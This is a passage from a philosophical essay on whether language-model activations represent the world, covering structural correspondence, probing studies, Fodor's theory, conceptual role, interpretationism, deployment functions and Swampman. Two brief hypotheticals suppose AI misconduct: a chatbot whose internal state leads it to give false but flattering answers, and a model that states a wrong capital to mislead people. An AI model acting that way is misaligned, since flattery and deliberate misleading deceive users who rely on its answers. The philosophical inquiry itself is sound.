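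These conditions exclude some plausible examples, such as honeybee dances. The dances vary systematically with the direction of nectar, and Millikan's mapping rule is based on this variation. But Shea denies that bees exploit a structural correspondence, because a bee doesn't compare different dances before deciding where to fly. He thinks the dance represents the nectar's location through correlation instead.

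An experiment with cartoon birds is a better example, and closer to what researchers find in neural networks. The birds differed in leg length and neck length. After people had learned to turn one bird into another, the distances between their patterns of brain activity for different birds matched how much the birds differed on both dimensions better than how much they differed in leg length alone. Shea's test is which match would most help people reach the target bird if it became more exact. The match to both dimensions would help most, so the distances probably represent how much the birds differ in leg and neck length together.

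### Colours, places and dates

The activations of a language model also have a geometry. An activation made up of *n* numbers is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and words with similar meanings, like "town" and "city", tend to produce nearby points. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "king" and adding the point for "woman" gave a point near the one for "queen".

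In 2021, Abdou and colleagues tested whether the activations of language models correspond to colours. They gave BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text, prompts that contained colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They then compared the activations with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates. Two methods of comparison showed a modest but statistically significant match, with terms for similar colours tending to produce similar activations.

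In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes, which take weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, to recover where a landmark was or when an event happened from the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models. The activations for events were ordered by date along certain directions in the space, and other directions corresponded to location on the Earth's surface.

A successful probe doesn't show that the models used the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that even useful information may be in a format that later stages can't easily use. For instance, the signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use that information. A successful linear probe suggests that a model's information about dates is in a usable format, because a later layer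 could compute the same weighted sum as the probe.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a further problem. People use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so patterns in text correspond to relations among colours. A model that mirrored only the patterns in text would also mirror the relations among colours, as a side effect. Similarly, a forger who copies an old map of France produces something that corresponds to France, but the forgery's success depends only on how well it matches the old map.

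Finding the same geometry in many models wouldn't rule this out. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models come to organise their activations in similar ways because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. Their evidence was that pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have them in another. Landau and Keren object that two models can be alike in this way even if nothing determines what their states represent. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models leave more room for accidental similarity. Many of the reported effects disappeared when the study corrected for this, although some more local similarities remained.

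### Whether the models use these correspondences

Williams writes about models that deal only in text, not those that control robots or act in a web browser. The best-known argument that such models can't represent anything but text is a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020). A clever octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages that two English speakers exchange, and then starts replying in place of one of them. It can send a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and seems unable to think about one. Structural correspondence might connect the octopus to coconuts anyway, but only if the octopus exploits it.

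For a model to exploit a correspondence, its later layers must first respond to the relation among its activations. Williams finds some evidence for this in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They asked models for the capital of Poland after giving the capital of France as an example. In certain layers, the model added a particular list of numbers to its activation, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it made the right capital more likely without making it the answer.

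Williams suggests that the model may find the difference between its activations for France and Paris and apply it to Poland:

Paris − France + Poland ≈ Warsaw.

He admits that this goes beyond what the experiment found. If he is right, the relation between a country's activation and its capital's affects the output, unlike the slight differences in colour between neurons, which don't affect what a brain does.

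The relation must also help the model succeed, and whether it does depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is then still a success if the model's task is to predict text, but a failure if its task is to name the capital.

Williams follows Shea in using training to decide which of these tasks a model has. In pre-training, a model does better by predicting the text even when the text is false, so its task is to produce probable text. In post-training, human judges may compare answers for helpfulness and honesty, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Williams argues that this process rejects false answers because they are false, so giving true answers can become part of the model's task. Even a text-only model could then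 have a task that depends on how the world is.

Human ratings support this conclusion less strongly than Williams suggests, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If they hadn't heard about Kraków, they would reward "Warsaw". Rewards based on checking answers against the facts would support the conclusion better, but what training selects for is disputed even when the reward is clear.

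Williams thinks a model can represent the world even if its task isn't to say what is true. A model that has only been pre-trained might use the real capitals of countries as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the right answer and then change it. Conversely, a model trained to give true answers might rely entirely on patterns among words.

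He therefore proposes an experiment. Text often mentions Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to correspond more closely either to the real capitals or to the most common pairings, and see which change improved the model's performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a model that has had only pre-training, and more accurate answers for one with suitable post-training.

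A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues came close to this design. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then changed the activations, much as others had done with Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves. Moving a city's activation away from its correct coordinates made the models much worse at identifying the city's country. Moving it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best performance.

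The supposed map therefore affected the answers. However, Williams points out that neither model had post-training with human feedback, so Chen and colleagues should have measured success by the probability of the text rather than the truth of the answers. They also didn't test whether a correspondence with patterns among words would explain the results equally well.

Even Williams's experiment might not fully separate the two explanations. "Sydney" may appear near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but the words "the capital of Australia is" are usually followed by "Canberra". A model could therefore mirror a more complicated pattern in text that matches the real capitals in almost every case. Researchers would need to test facts that most text states incorrectly, using a model whose training had rewarded it for getting such facts right.

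## Accounts that do not rest on history

The theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea imply that two systems can be exactly alike inside and still differ in what their states represent, because their histories differ. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds this hard to accept for language models. Some philosophers hold that a model's words can refer to things only once human feedback has shaped the model. If a pre-trained model were already so good that post-training left every weight unchanged, then on this view its words would refer to things after post-training but not before, although nothing in the model had changed.

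Other accounts of content rely on present facts, so most of them would assign the same content to a duplicate with no history. They differ over which present facts matter.

### Foxes that depend on dogs

Jerry Fodor published his own theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in 1990. It starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the state D means *dog* if it meets three conditions:

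1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. Anything else that causes D does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause D whether or not the other thing did.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It isn't enough that one connection led to the other in the past.

Under these conditions, D means *dog*, and the animal is mistaken when a fox triggers D. If dogs stopped triggering D, foxes would stop too, since a fox triggers D only when the animal takes it for a dog. But if foxes stopped triggering D, perhaps because the animal's eyesight improved, dogs would still trigger it. D does not mean *dog or fox* because the connection between *dog or fox* and D also depends on the connection between dogs and D, and not the other way round. It makes no difference how many foxes there are or whether the animal met any while it was learning.

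The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's. A dog that salivates at food can learn to salivate at a bell, and the bell has this effect only because food already had it. But salivation isn't about food. Once the dog has learned the connection, the bell might still make it salivate for a while even if food no longer did, so the dependence is only historical.

Retinal patterns cause more trouble for Fodor's conditions. Suppose, unrealistically, that all dogs produce the same pattern on the animal's retina, and that D occurs only in response to this pattern. If the pattern stopped triggering D, dogs would stop triggering it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop triggering D while the pattern still triggered it. The connection between dogs and D therefore depends on the connection between the pattern and D, and not vice versa. By Fodor's conditions, D means the retinal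 pattern rather than dogs.

Real dogs produce many patterns, as well as sounds. No single pattern can be the content of D, because dogs would still trigger D if that pattern stopped doing so. *Dog* can't be the content either, because each pattern would still trigger D if dogs came to look and sound different. There may be no connection on which all the others depend, in which case the theory gives D no content.

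This also makes the verdict about foxes less secure. If dogs came to look like sheep, a fox in poor light would still trigger D. Fodor needs to suppose that the connection between dogs and D breaks because of a change inside the animal rather than a change in dogs, and he needs a reason to prefer that kind of break.

Many critics think the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. D is a neurochemical event, and it would be surprising if foxes could cause it only because dogs can. The obvious explanation is that D means *dog* and the animal mistakes foxes for dogs, but Fodor can't use this, because he wants the dependence to explain what D means. Learning might explain the dependence without appeal to meaning if, for example, rewards in the presence of dogs built the mechanism that foxes now set off. But then D's history would explain much of what Fodor wanted to explain with present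 laws.

Some causes of D don't seem to depend on dogs. Adams and Aizawa point out that a well-placed electrode could trigger almost any brain state, whatever else triggers it. Neural networks raise a similar problem, since researchers can add a pattern directly to an activation. Fodor could exclude such causes, but he would have to explain why without relying on what D means.

### Concepts that explain one another

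Fodor's theory, like Dretske's, bases a state's content on what causes the state. This is hard to apply to a state that means *plus* or *not*, because addition and negation don't cause anything. Conceptual role theories instead base content on how a state interacts with other states. For example, a symbol means *and* if combining it with two truths gives a truth and combining it with any other pair gives a falsehood.

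Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend this approach and apply it to AI. They point out that most people can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, but *f* = *ma* still means something to them because it relates force, mass and acceleration to one another. Postage stamps are a more everyday example. A country might make its stamps of glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. These would have no physical feature in common with our stamps, but they would all be stamps because, roughly, someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

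On this account, a language model has part of the concept of a stamp once it assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters for delivery. Text can teach a model such roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also hold that we can tell what a model's states mean only by examining how those states relate to each other, not from its training data or the task it was trained on. A state's content depends only on its role, though training may explain how it got that role.

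Piantadosi and Hill give a similar answer to Bender and Koller's octopus example. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, so it lacks part of the concept of a coconut. But someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O also lacks part of a concept, and nobody concludes that "water" means nothing to her. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

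The usual objection is that a concept's role alone doesn't determine what it refers to. In a world that is the mirror image of ours, people would use the same words as we do, but "left" would be their word for the side we call right. They would write, as we do, that most people are right-handed and that the heart is slightly to the left. A model trained on their text would be identical to one trained on ours, including the relations among its states, yet "left" would refer to opposite sides in the two worlds. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relations between concepts allow you to determine what the concepts refer to, but in this case they don't. Reference also seems necessary here, since anyone following the model's directions needs to know which side "left" refers to.

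The natural response is to include perception and action in the role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism, which explains the meaning of a sentence by the inferences it takes part in, needs some connection with the world. Speakers go from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from what they say or hear to what they do. But if part of D's role is that dogs cause it, the theory, like causal theories, has to explain why D isn't also about foxes and retinal patterns, which can cause it too.

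Søgaard is more optimistic about internal structure. The geometry of word representations is so similar across languages that researchers can match many English words with their German equivalents without a dictionary. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how the words of each language relate to each other. He thinks models have at least a weak kind of reference, to some other representation of the world if not to the world itself. But the matching shows only that "dog" and "Hund" have similar roles, not what either refers to, because an English model from our world and a German one from the mirror world would match just as well.

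*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another reply, which is that models can borrow reference from people. Few of us have had perceptual contact with the mathematician Peano, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community that has used his name. Mandelkern and Linzen suggested in 2024 that language models might inherit reference in the same way. This would explain why a model trained on our text means left by "left". But this explanation relies on a history of use, and it applies more obviously to the words a model produces than to its activations.

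Conceptual role theories also have difficulty explaining mistakes. Suppose a model connects "capital of Australia" with Sydney. It may have the concept *capital* and be wrong about Australia, or it may have a slightly different concept, perhaps *most famous city*, and be right. If every connection contributes to content, there is no obvious way to decide between these interpretations. The theory needs to separate the connections that fix what a concept means from those that only reflect what its owner thinks, and philosophers have never agreed on how to do this.

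### Believers as predictable agents

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls interpretationists, start from the whole person or animal rather than from an inner state. On their view, to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's instructions for making such an interpretation. You first decide to treat something as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, you predict that it will act to get what it wants, based on what it believes. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

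Suppose an animal freezes when a dog comes into view, and takes a longer path home if a dog is lying across the usual one. We can predict both behaviors by assuming that the animal believes a dog is nearby and wants to avoid it. The belief belongs to the animal as a whole, and its brain need not contain a state like D that means *dog*.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to AI in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their definition, quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder have begun to test how well such hypotheses predict the behaviour of actual models. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. In his view, whether there are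 plates depends only on whether the best geological theory includes them, and whether there are beliefs depends in the same way on the best theory of behaviour. He adds that beliefs needn't involve structured internal representations.

If Goldstein and Lederman are right, researchers can say that a model has a belief without first finding that belief among its activations. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) similarly argue that researchers should start from behaviour. They think current methods of matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile.

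One problem is that interpretation seems too easy. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that any behaviour looks rational if we assume strange enough beliefs and preferences. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia might believe this, or it might believe the capital is Canberra and want to mislead people. Wilder therefore thinks we cannot avoid some standard for what an agent ought to believe and do. Dennett's instructions include such a standard, but they refer to the agent's purpose. An animal's purposes plausibly come from evolution and learning, and a model's from its training or its users. So history may still help determine what an agent believes, even on a theory that defines belief by prediction.

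Prediction might also succeed where there are no beliefs. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say next. Treating it as a rational speaker would predict its replies very well, but most people don't think a giant lookup table believes anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that talk of beliefs is an effective way to predict real language models, but holds that the beliefs belong to a fictional character that the model generates.

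Goldstein would say that there is no fact about belief that the prediction leaves out. But the comparison with tectonic plates supports him less than it seems to. The reply in the newsletter is that geologists infer that plates exist as things with effects of their own. If drilling had found no plates, geologists would have revised their theory, however useful it had been for predicting earthquakes. An interpretationist who opened Block's machine and found a table wouldn't revise anything unless the table's contents affected what the machine would do next. David Chalmers is more cautious. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

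Whatever its merits as a theory of belief, interpretationism is little help in explaining simpler states. We can't use it to determine whether a particular activation represents dogs or the word "dog", except by looking at what the whole system does.

### What people deploy a system to do

Some philosophers think the states of AI systems get their content from the purposes people build the systems for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper, proposes replacing historical functions with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting the next token.

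The function of a component is then whatever it does that helps the system perform its own function. Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers can't have given functions to the parts of a neural network, because they don't know what those parts do. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Forming plates is the minerals' function because that is how they help the concrete do this. Similarly, an activation could have the function of carrying information about capital cities if that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions, even if nobody has noticed it.

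The paper sets three requirements for functions of this kind:

- **Normativity.** A component must be able to malfunction. If its function were just whatever causal role it happens to play, then a component that stopped helping would only have changed its role. Deployment functions set a standard, because people deploy the system to do something in particular.
- **Misrepresentation.** A component that has the function of carrying information about something misrepresents when it fails to do so.
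- **Explanatory relevance.** The functions should suit the purposes for which researchers say that parts of a network represent things, such as predicting failures and making models more useful.

Historical functions also meet the first two requirements, but the paper argues that they fail the third. Researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use a model for now, and training may have favoured something else.

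Deployment functions may not fully meet the first requirement. Millikan's objection to theories of function that leave out history seems to apply here too, since a component that has permanently stopped helping the system would have no function left that it could fail to perform. The paper could appeal to what the component used to do, which would bring history back, or to what its counterparts do in undamaged copies of the model. The second option would work as long as such copies exist.

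Deployment functions don't always suit researchers' purposes either. Suppose a chatbot has a state that tracks the user's opinions and leads it to give false but flattering answers. The state makes the chatbot worse at answering factual questions, so it doesn't contribute to the function for which the company deployed the chatbot. On the paper's definition, the state then has no component function and represents nothing. But a researcher who wanted to predict the chatbot's failures would have good reason to say that the state represents the user's opinions.

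The content that deployment functions provide also appears to be derived. In Williams's imaginary case, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and most people go on writing "Warsaw". One company might use a model to name capitals, while another uses an exact copy to predict what people will write. If the same activation helps with both tasks, it could represent Poland's capital in the first company's model and people's usual answer in the second's. The activation would be like state Q in Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine after the move to Panama.

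*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that a state's meaning can be independent of interpretation even if external factors fix it, as they do on Millikan's theory. Content that depends on something outside the system is therefore not necessarily derived. Here, however, the external factors are people's purposes. The content is still less directly derived than the content of "%", because nobody has to decide what an activation means. People choose the task, and facts about the network determine which states contribute to it and how. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly holds that a chatbot's words refer derivatively, because of the intentions behind its design.

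Derived content may be all an engineer needs to describe how a network does its job. But it would be a strange basis for belief, because a model's beliefs about Poland could then change just because a different customer had bought the model.

### Content from experience

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that content doesn't require causal connections with the world, because some content comes from conscious experience alone. They say there is something it is like to see a red apple, and something different it is like to believe that there are more than ten Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two). Two people could have exactly the same experiences even if one were looking at a red apple and the other were hallucinating. It would seem to both of them that there is a red apple there, so their states would share some content.

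Horgan and Tienson add that experience depends directly only on what happens inside a person. The apple helps cause the experience but isn't part of it. If both claims are true, some content doesn't consist in any relation to the outside world, past or present.

Dretske and Michael Tye reject the second claim. They hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the person's environment. If so, two people with the same experiences must also have suitably similar relations to the world, and the thought experiment can't leave those relations open. Many causal theorists could also accept the argument's conclusion, because they claim only that certain causal relations are enough for content, not that all content requires them.

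The appeal to experience is most persuasive for states like seeming to see an apple. It is less helpful for the unconscious states that guide a hand to a cup, or for a sleeping mathematician's belief about Mersenne primes. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* describes this approach as first-personal and causal theories as third-personal. The difference matters for machines because, if content came only from experience, a probe could show what an activation correlates with, but we couldn't tell whether the activation was about anything without knowing whether the network was conscious.

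### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept most of what Millikan and Dretske say about simple minds, including that many inner states respond reliably to features of the environment, influence behaviour, and exist because they did so in the past. But they deny that this gives the states content. A frog's signal may have the function of guiding its tongue towards flies without having the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". They call the difficulty of explaining how content could arise from such functions the Hard Problem of Content. In their view, biology can't solve it, and content appears only with social practices.

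In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) distinguish two demands in this objection. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that correlation is not content, and other critics add that giving a state the function of correlating with something doesn't make it true or false either.

Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't build content from correlations. Suppose a confused bee dances at random, and there happens to be nectar where her dance specifies. Her dance is true, although it carried no information about the nectar. Whether a dance is true therefore depends on the mapping rule, which comes from how producers and consumers developed together, and not on any correlation in the particular case. This reply defends Millikan well, but not Dretske or Neander, whose theories do rely on correlations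 or causes.

Some critics insist that this still isn't real truth or falsity. Mann and Pain complain that these critics rarely say what is missing, though John Haugeland is clearer than most. He imagines insect-eating birds living among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have evolved a mechanism that stops them attacking anything yellow. It also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although butterflies with these stripes are generally edible. Haugeland says the birds don't mistake the stripes for yellow. In his view, a single bird can malfunction, but nothing in biology could make the whole species wrong, because the mechanism normally responds to both yellow and the stripes.

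Haugeland is right that the birds can't be wrong about yellow in particular, but they can still be wrong about whether a butterfly is poisonous. On Millikan's theory, the state that stops them attacking represents poison, since avoiding butterflies helped their ancestors only when the butterflies were poisonous. Every bird of the species is therefore mistaken whenever it rejects an edible striped butterfly. People, by contrast, can check a colour with an instrument or by comparing it with other things, and they expect the results to agree. For Haugeland, real representation requires a commitment to this kind of consistency. Mann and Pain suggest that the commitment might itself depend on functions that come from learning and culture, and Haugeland doesn't show that it couldn't.

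If truth were the only issue, Hutto and Myin's disagreement with Millikan might be merely verbal. Both sides think the frog's signal has a function involving flies and can fail to perform it. Millikan calls this failure falsity, while Hutto and Myin speak of "Ur-intentionality", a contentless directedness towards things.

Their second demand means the disagreement is not only about words. They hold that a state with content must present its object in a particular way. For example, someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. They argue, as Fodor does about the frog, that selection can't explain this because it doesn't distinguish between descriptions of the same thing.

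Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to explain ways of presenting things. Philosophers introduced these to explain how people can have different beliefs about the same object, and Millikan has offered an explanation that does without them. Rejecting this requirement is reasonable for a beaver's splash, which can be true or false without presenting danger in any special way. For beliefs, the case for rejecting it depends heavily on whether Millikan's explanation works, because a person worried about the Mad Strangler may sit happily next to Jones if she doesn't know that he is the Strangler.

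## Whether a duplicate without the history would have content

In his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by his words and have no thoughts. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, for example, because he has never met them.

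### What Davidson used the story to show

Davidson used Swampman to illustrate his own theory in an essay where he wanted to explain how people can know what they think without evidence, even though what they think depends partly on things outside them. Philosophers now usually treat Swampman as an objection to historical theories of content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as a potential objection to Davidson's own theory.

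Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid looks and tastes just like water. A woman there could be physically just like a woman on Earth and still mean something different by "water", because she learned the word from a different liquid. Some philosophers concluded that thoughts aren't in the head, and that people may not know what they are thinking. Davidson answered that a sunburn is a condition of the skin, although it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. Likewise, a thought can be a state of the brain even if its past helps make it the thought it is.

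Davidson based his case on how we interpret speakers rather than on the Swampman story, and wrote that "no science fiction or thought experiments are required". If only seeing the moon makes someone accept a sentence, that sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". An interpreter therefore has to know what a speaker's words have been connected with, and Swampman's words haven't been connected with anything. Davidson added that an artificial or accidental creature could think, but that Swampman would first need time to acquire the right causal history.

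Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984. She was interested in its lack of evolutionary ancestors, while Davidson was interested in its lack of a personal past in which it could have learned about things.

### The argument against historical theories

The objection that other philosophers have drawn from the story goes as follows:

1. Swampman behaves exactly as Davidson would have behaved in the same situations.
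2. Beliefs and desires are the best explanation of Davidson's behaviour. The same behaviour, produced by the same kind of brain, has the same best explanation in Swampman.
3. So Swampman has beliefs and desires, and therefore has states with content.
4. If content depends on historical function, none of Swampman's states has content, because nothing selected or trained them.
5. So content does not depend on historical function.

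Consciousness makes it more tempting to conclude that Swampman's states have content. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at any moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman can have an experience of red. It presumably seems to him that something red is there, and that seems to be a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denies that experience depends only on the present state of the body, while Neander and Papineau hold that a creature could be conscious without having states that are really about anything.

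### Whether intuition can settle what content is

The standard reply compares content with water. In 1700, water that wasn't H₂O would naturally have seemed possible, but if water just is H₂O, it never was. Similarly, Millikan and Neander argue that a Swampman with beliefs only seems possible. They accept that Swampman could exist, but deny that he would believe anything.

This shows how the intuition could be wrong, but not that it is. Chemists had evidence about what samples of water have in common, and historical theorists need a comparable reason to think that states with content share a kind of history. Millikan (1996) offers one in *On Swampkinds*. A science needs groups whose members resemble one another for a reason. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from other frogs and selection removes harmful mutations. Psychologists can generalise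 about people for the same reason.

Swampman resembles Davidson because their molecules have the same arrangement, which is not why people resemble one another. People generally salivate, so we can infer that Davidson does, and from Davidson we can infer that Swampman does. But only this one coincidence connects Swampman with people in general. Chance could equally have produced a duplicate of an elephant, the Eiffel Tower or anything in between, so swamp people don't form a natural group for a science to study. Millikan adds that Swampman's brain can't work well or badly, because thinking is no more its function than any other use it could be put to, such as being eaten.

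This is a good reason to exclude Swampman from the human species, but a weaker one to exclude him from the things that have beliefs. If creatures on another planet had beliefs, they wouldn't have inherited them from our ancestors. Millikan's defenders could say that selection had made these creatures like us because they faced similar problems. History would then explain why so many creatures have beliefs, but it wouldn't follow that having beliefs consists in having that history.

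Papineau used to defend the comparison with water in this way, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau agreed that it would be wrong. Their consciousness wouldn't be enough to explain why, because most people think cows are conscious and still eat beef. Killing people seems worse than killing cows partly because people have plans and relationships, which require states with content.

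In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a theory about the actual world, where the states that do the job of beliefs are states with historical functions. Other states might do that job in an imaginary world, but this is no objection to the theory, just as an imaginary liquid that quenched thirst just like water would be no objection to the chemistry of water. Papineau can even allow that Swampman has beliefs, if "belief" applies to whatever does the job.

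This avoids the objection but has a serious drawback. If doing a certain job is enough to make something a belief, then beliefs may happen to have historical functions, but those functions don't make them about anything. Schulte objects that even the possibility of a Swampman with content is incompatible with reducing content to function. Papineau concedes that his reply would fail if there were many actual swamp people. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the same kind of objection doesn't need a fictitious creature. Artificial systems could also raise the problem, because a network that did the job of a believer without the right history would be an actual case.

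### How soon content could arrive

Other philosophers accept that Swampman starts without content but think he would soon acquire some. On Shea's theory, if Swampman reaches for a sandwich, eats it and stays alive as a result, getting food begins to be one of his brain's tasks. The states that guided his hand can then start to represent where food is. But he may never use the state that corresponds to Davidson's thoughts about molybdenum, in which case it would remain without content.

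Lalor (1998) argues in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that a single act could be enough to give the duplicate's states content. Suppose the original man was about to wave away a fly when his duplicate appeared. The duplicate starts to wave his hand. If there is no fly near him, he soon stops, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. According to Lalor, the duplicate's states are then about the fly, because his contact with it explains why they continue. Lalor thinks the states would still be about nothing if someone moved the duplicate from planet to planet too quickly for him to finish looking at anything.

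Millikan and Neander would not accept this. They hold that learning can't begin unless evolution has already given functions to the mechanisms that learn, so that Swampman could acquire only what Neander calls "replica-beliefs". Shea's position is more plausible here, since food can reinforce Swampman's actions whether or not he has ancestors.

Quick learning makes the verdict on Swampman less strange but doesn't answer the argument. On the historical view, if Swampman asks for coffee as he leaves the swamp, his request means nothing, but after some practice the same words mean that he wants coffee, even though the mechanism that produces them may have hardly changed. Anyone who thought his behaviour required beliefs will think it required them from the start.

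### Explaining the intuition away

In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Dan Ryder tries to explain why Swampman seems to have beliefs that are true or false. He begins with the widely accepted point that Swampman can't think about Davidson's mother, because he has never had contact with her. Ryder holds that Swampman can't think about anything else either, even the colour red. In his view, the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, builds models of whatever has shaped it.

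He compares the cortex with a machine that makes a mould of a hat, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. The result is a model of that hat because that hat was its template. If the machine malfunctioned and produced a blob that looked like Elvis, the blob wouldn't be a model of Elvis. On this view, Swampman's brain is full of structures like that blob. Dretske used a similar example of a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his car. The duplicate's petrol gauge doesn't have the function of showing how much petrol there is, so it doesn't represent the amount.

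Swampman can still find his way around Davidson's house because a structure in his brain matches its layout. A hiker could likewise use a rock that happened to have the right shape as a model of the house. Ryder suggests that we can treat Swampman's states as if they were about the house when we explain what he does. Ryder even allows that Swampman has beliefs and desires, because Swampman's brain uses its models in the right ways, but denies that these beliefs are true or false.

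The difference between Davidson and his duplicate, Swampman, appears when a brain state fits the world poorly. Suppose one of Davidson's brain states fits elms and beeches equally badly. If elms shaped it, it represents elms, and he has some false beliefs about elms. Neither kind of tree shaped the same state in Swampman, so there is no fact about whether he is wrong about elms or about beeches.

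Ryder's reply answers the second premise directly, because it explains Swampman's success without giving him true beliefs. But it depends on a particular theory of the cortex, and its conclusion is still hard to accept, because if Swampman sees a puddle and steps over it, he seems to be right that there is a puddle.

### Whether explaining behaviour requires the past

If the match between Swampman's brain and the house explains how he gets around, the same match explains how Davidson did. Critics can therefore argue that a scientific explanation of present behaviour doesn't need the past. A scientist who knew everything about the present state of either man's brain and surroundings could predict his next movement without knowing where the brain came from.

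Papineau accepts that history doesn't give a state its causal powers in the way that molecular structure gives water its powers. He compares knowing a state's history to knowing that a spinning wheel was originally a bicycle, which would help explain the spinning wheel's odd features. But he admits that someone who fully understood the spinning wheel's present powers wouldn't need to know its origin. The comparison therefore shows that history can be useful evidence, but not that content depends on it.

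Millikan's better answer is that present dispositions can't settle what a thought is about. Suppose Swampman has a state that Davidson's wife would trigger. Her sister might trigger it too, and Davidson's wife might not if she were in disguise. To say that the state is about Davidson's wife, we have to decide which possible encounters count. They might include ones in which Swampman has glasses, or in which somebody brings a lookalike from Australia. Swampman has no species or training to determine which conditions are normal for him, so we can't settle the question by counting only encounters in normal conditions.

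Bence Nanay has proposed a theory of functions based on possibilities instead of history. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart then has the function of pumping blood as soon as he exists, and his brain states can have content. However, a nose would also help its owner survive if it gave off a gas that repelled tigers, and noses don't have that function. Nanay's theory therefore needs a limit on which possibilities count, as theories based on dispositions do.

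The critics are right that history adds nothing to a complete physical prediction of someone's movements, but psychology also explains why people's behaviour suits their surroundings. Davidson went to the right door because he had learned where it was, while Swampman goes to the right door because of an extraordinary coincidence. This weakens the second premise, since the explanations of the two men's behaviour partly differ. It doesn't show that Swampman has no beliefs, because a belief could guide someone to a door however he came to have it.

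### Two lucky networks

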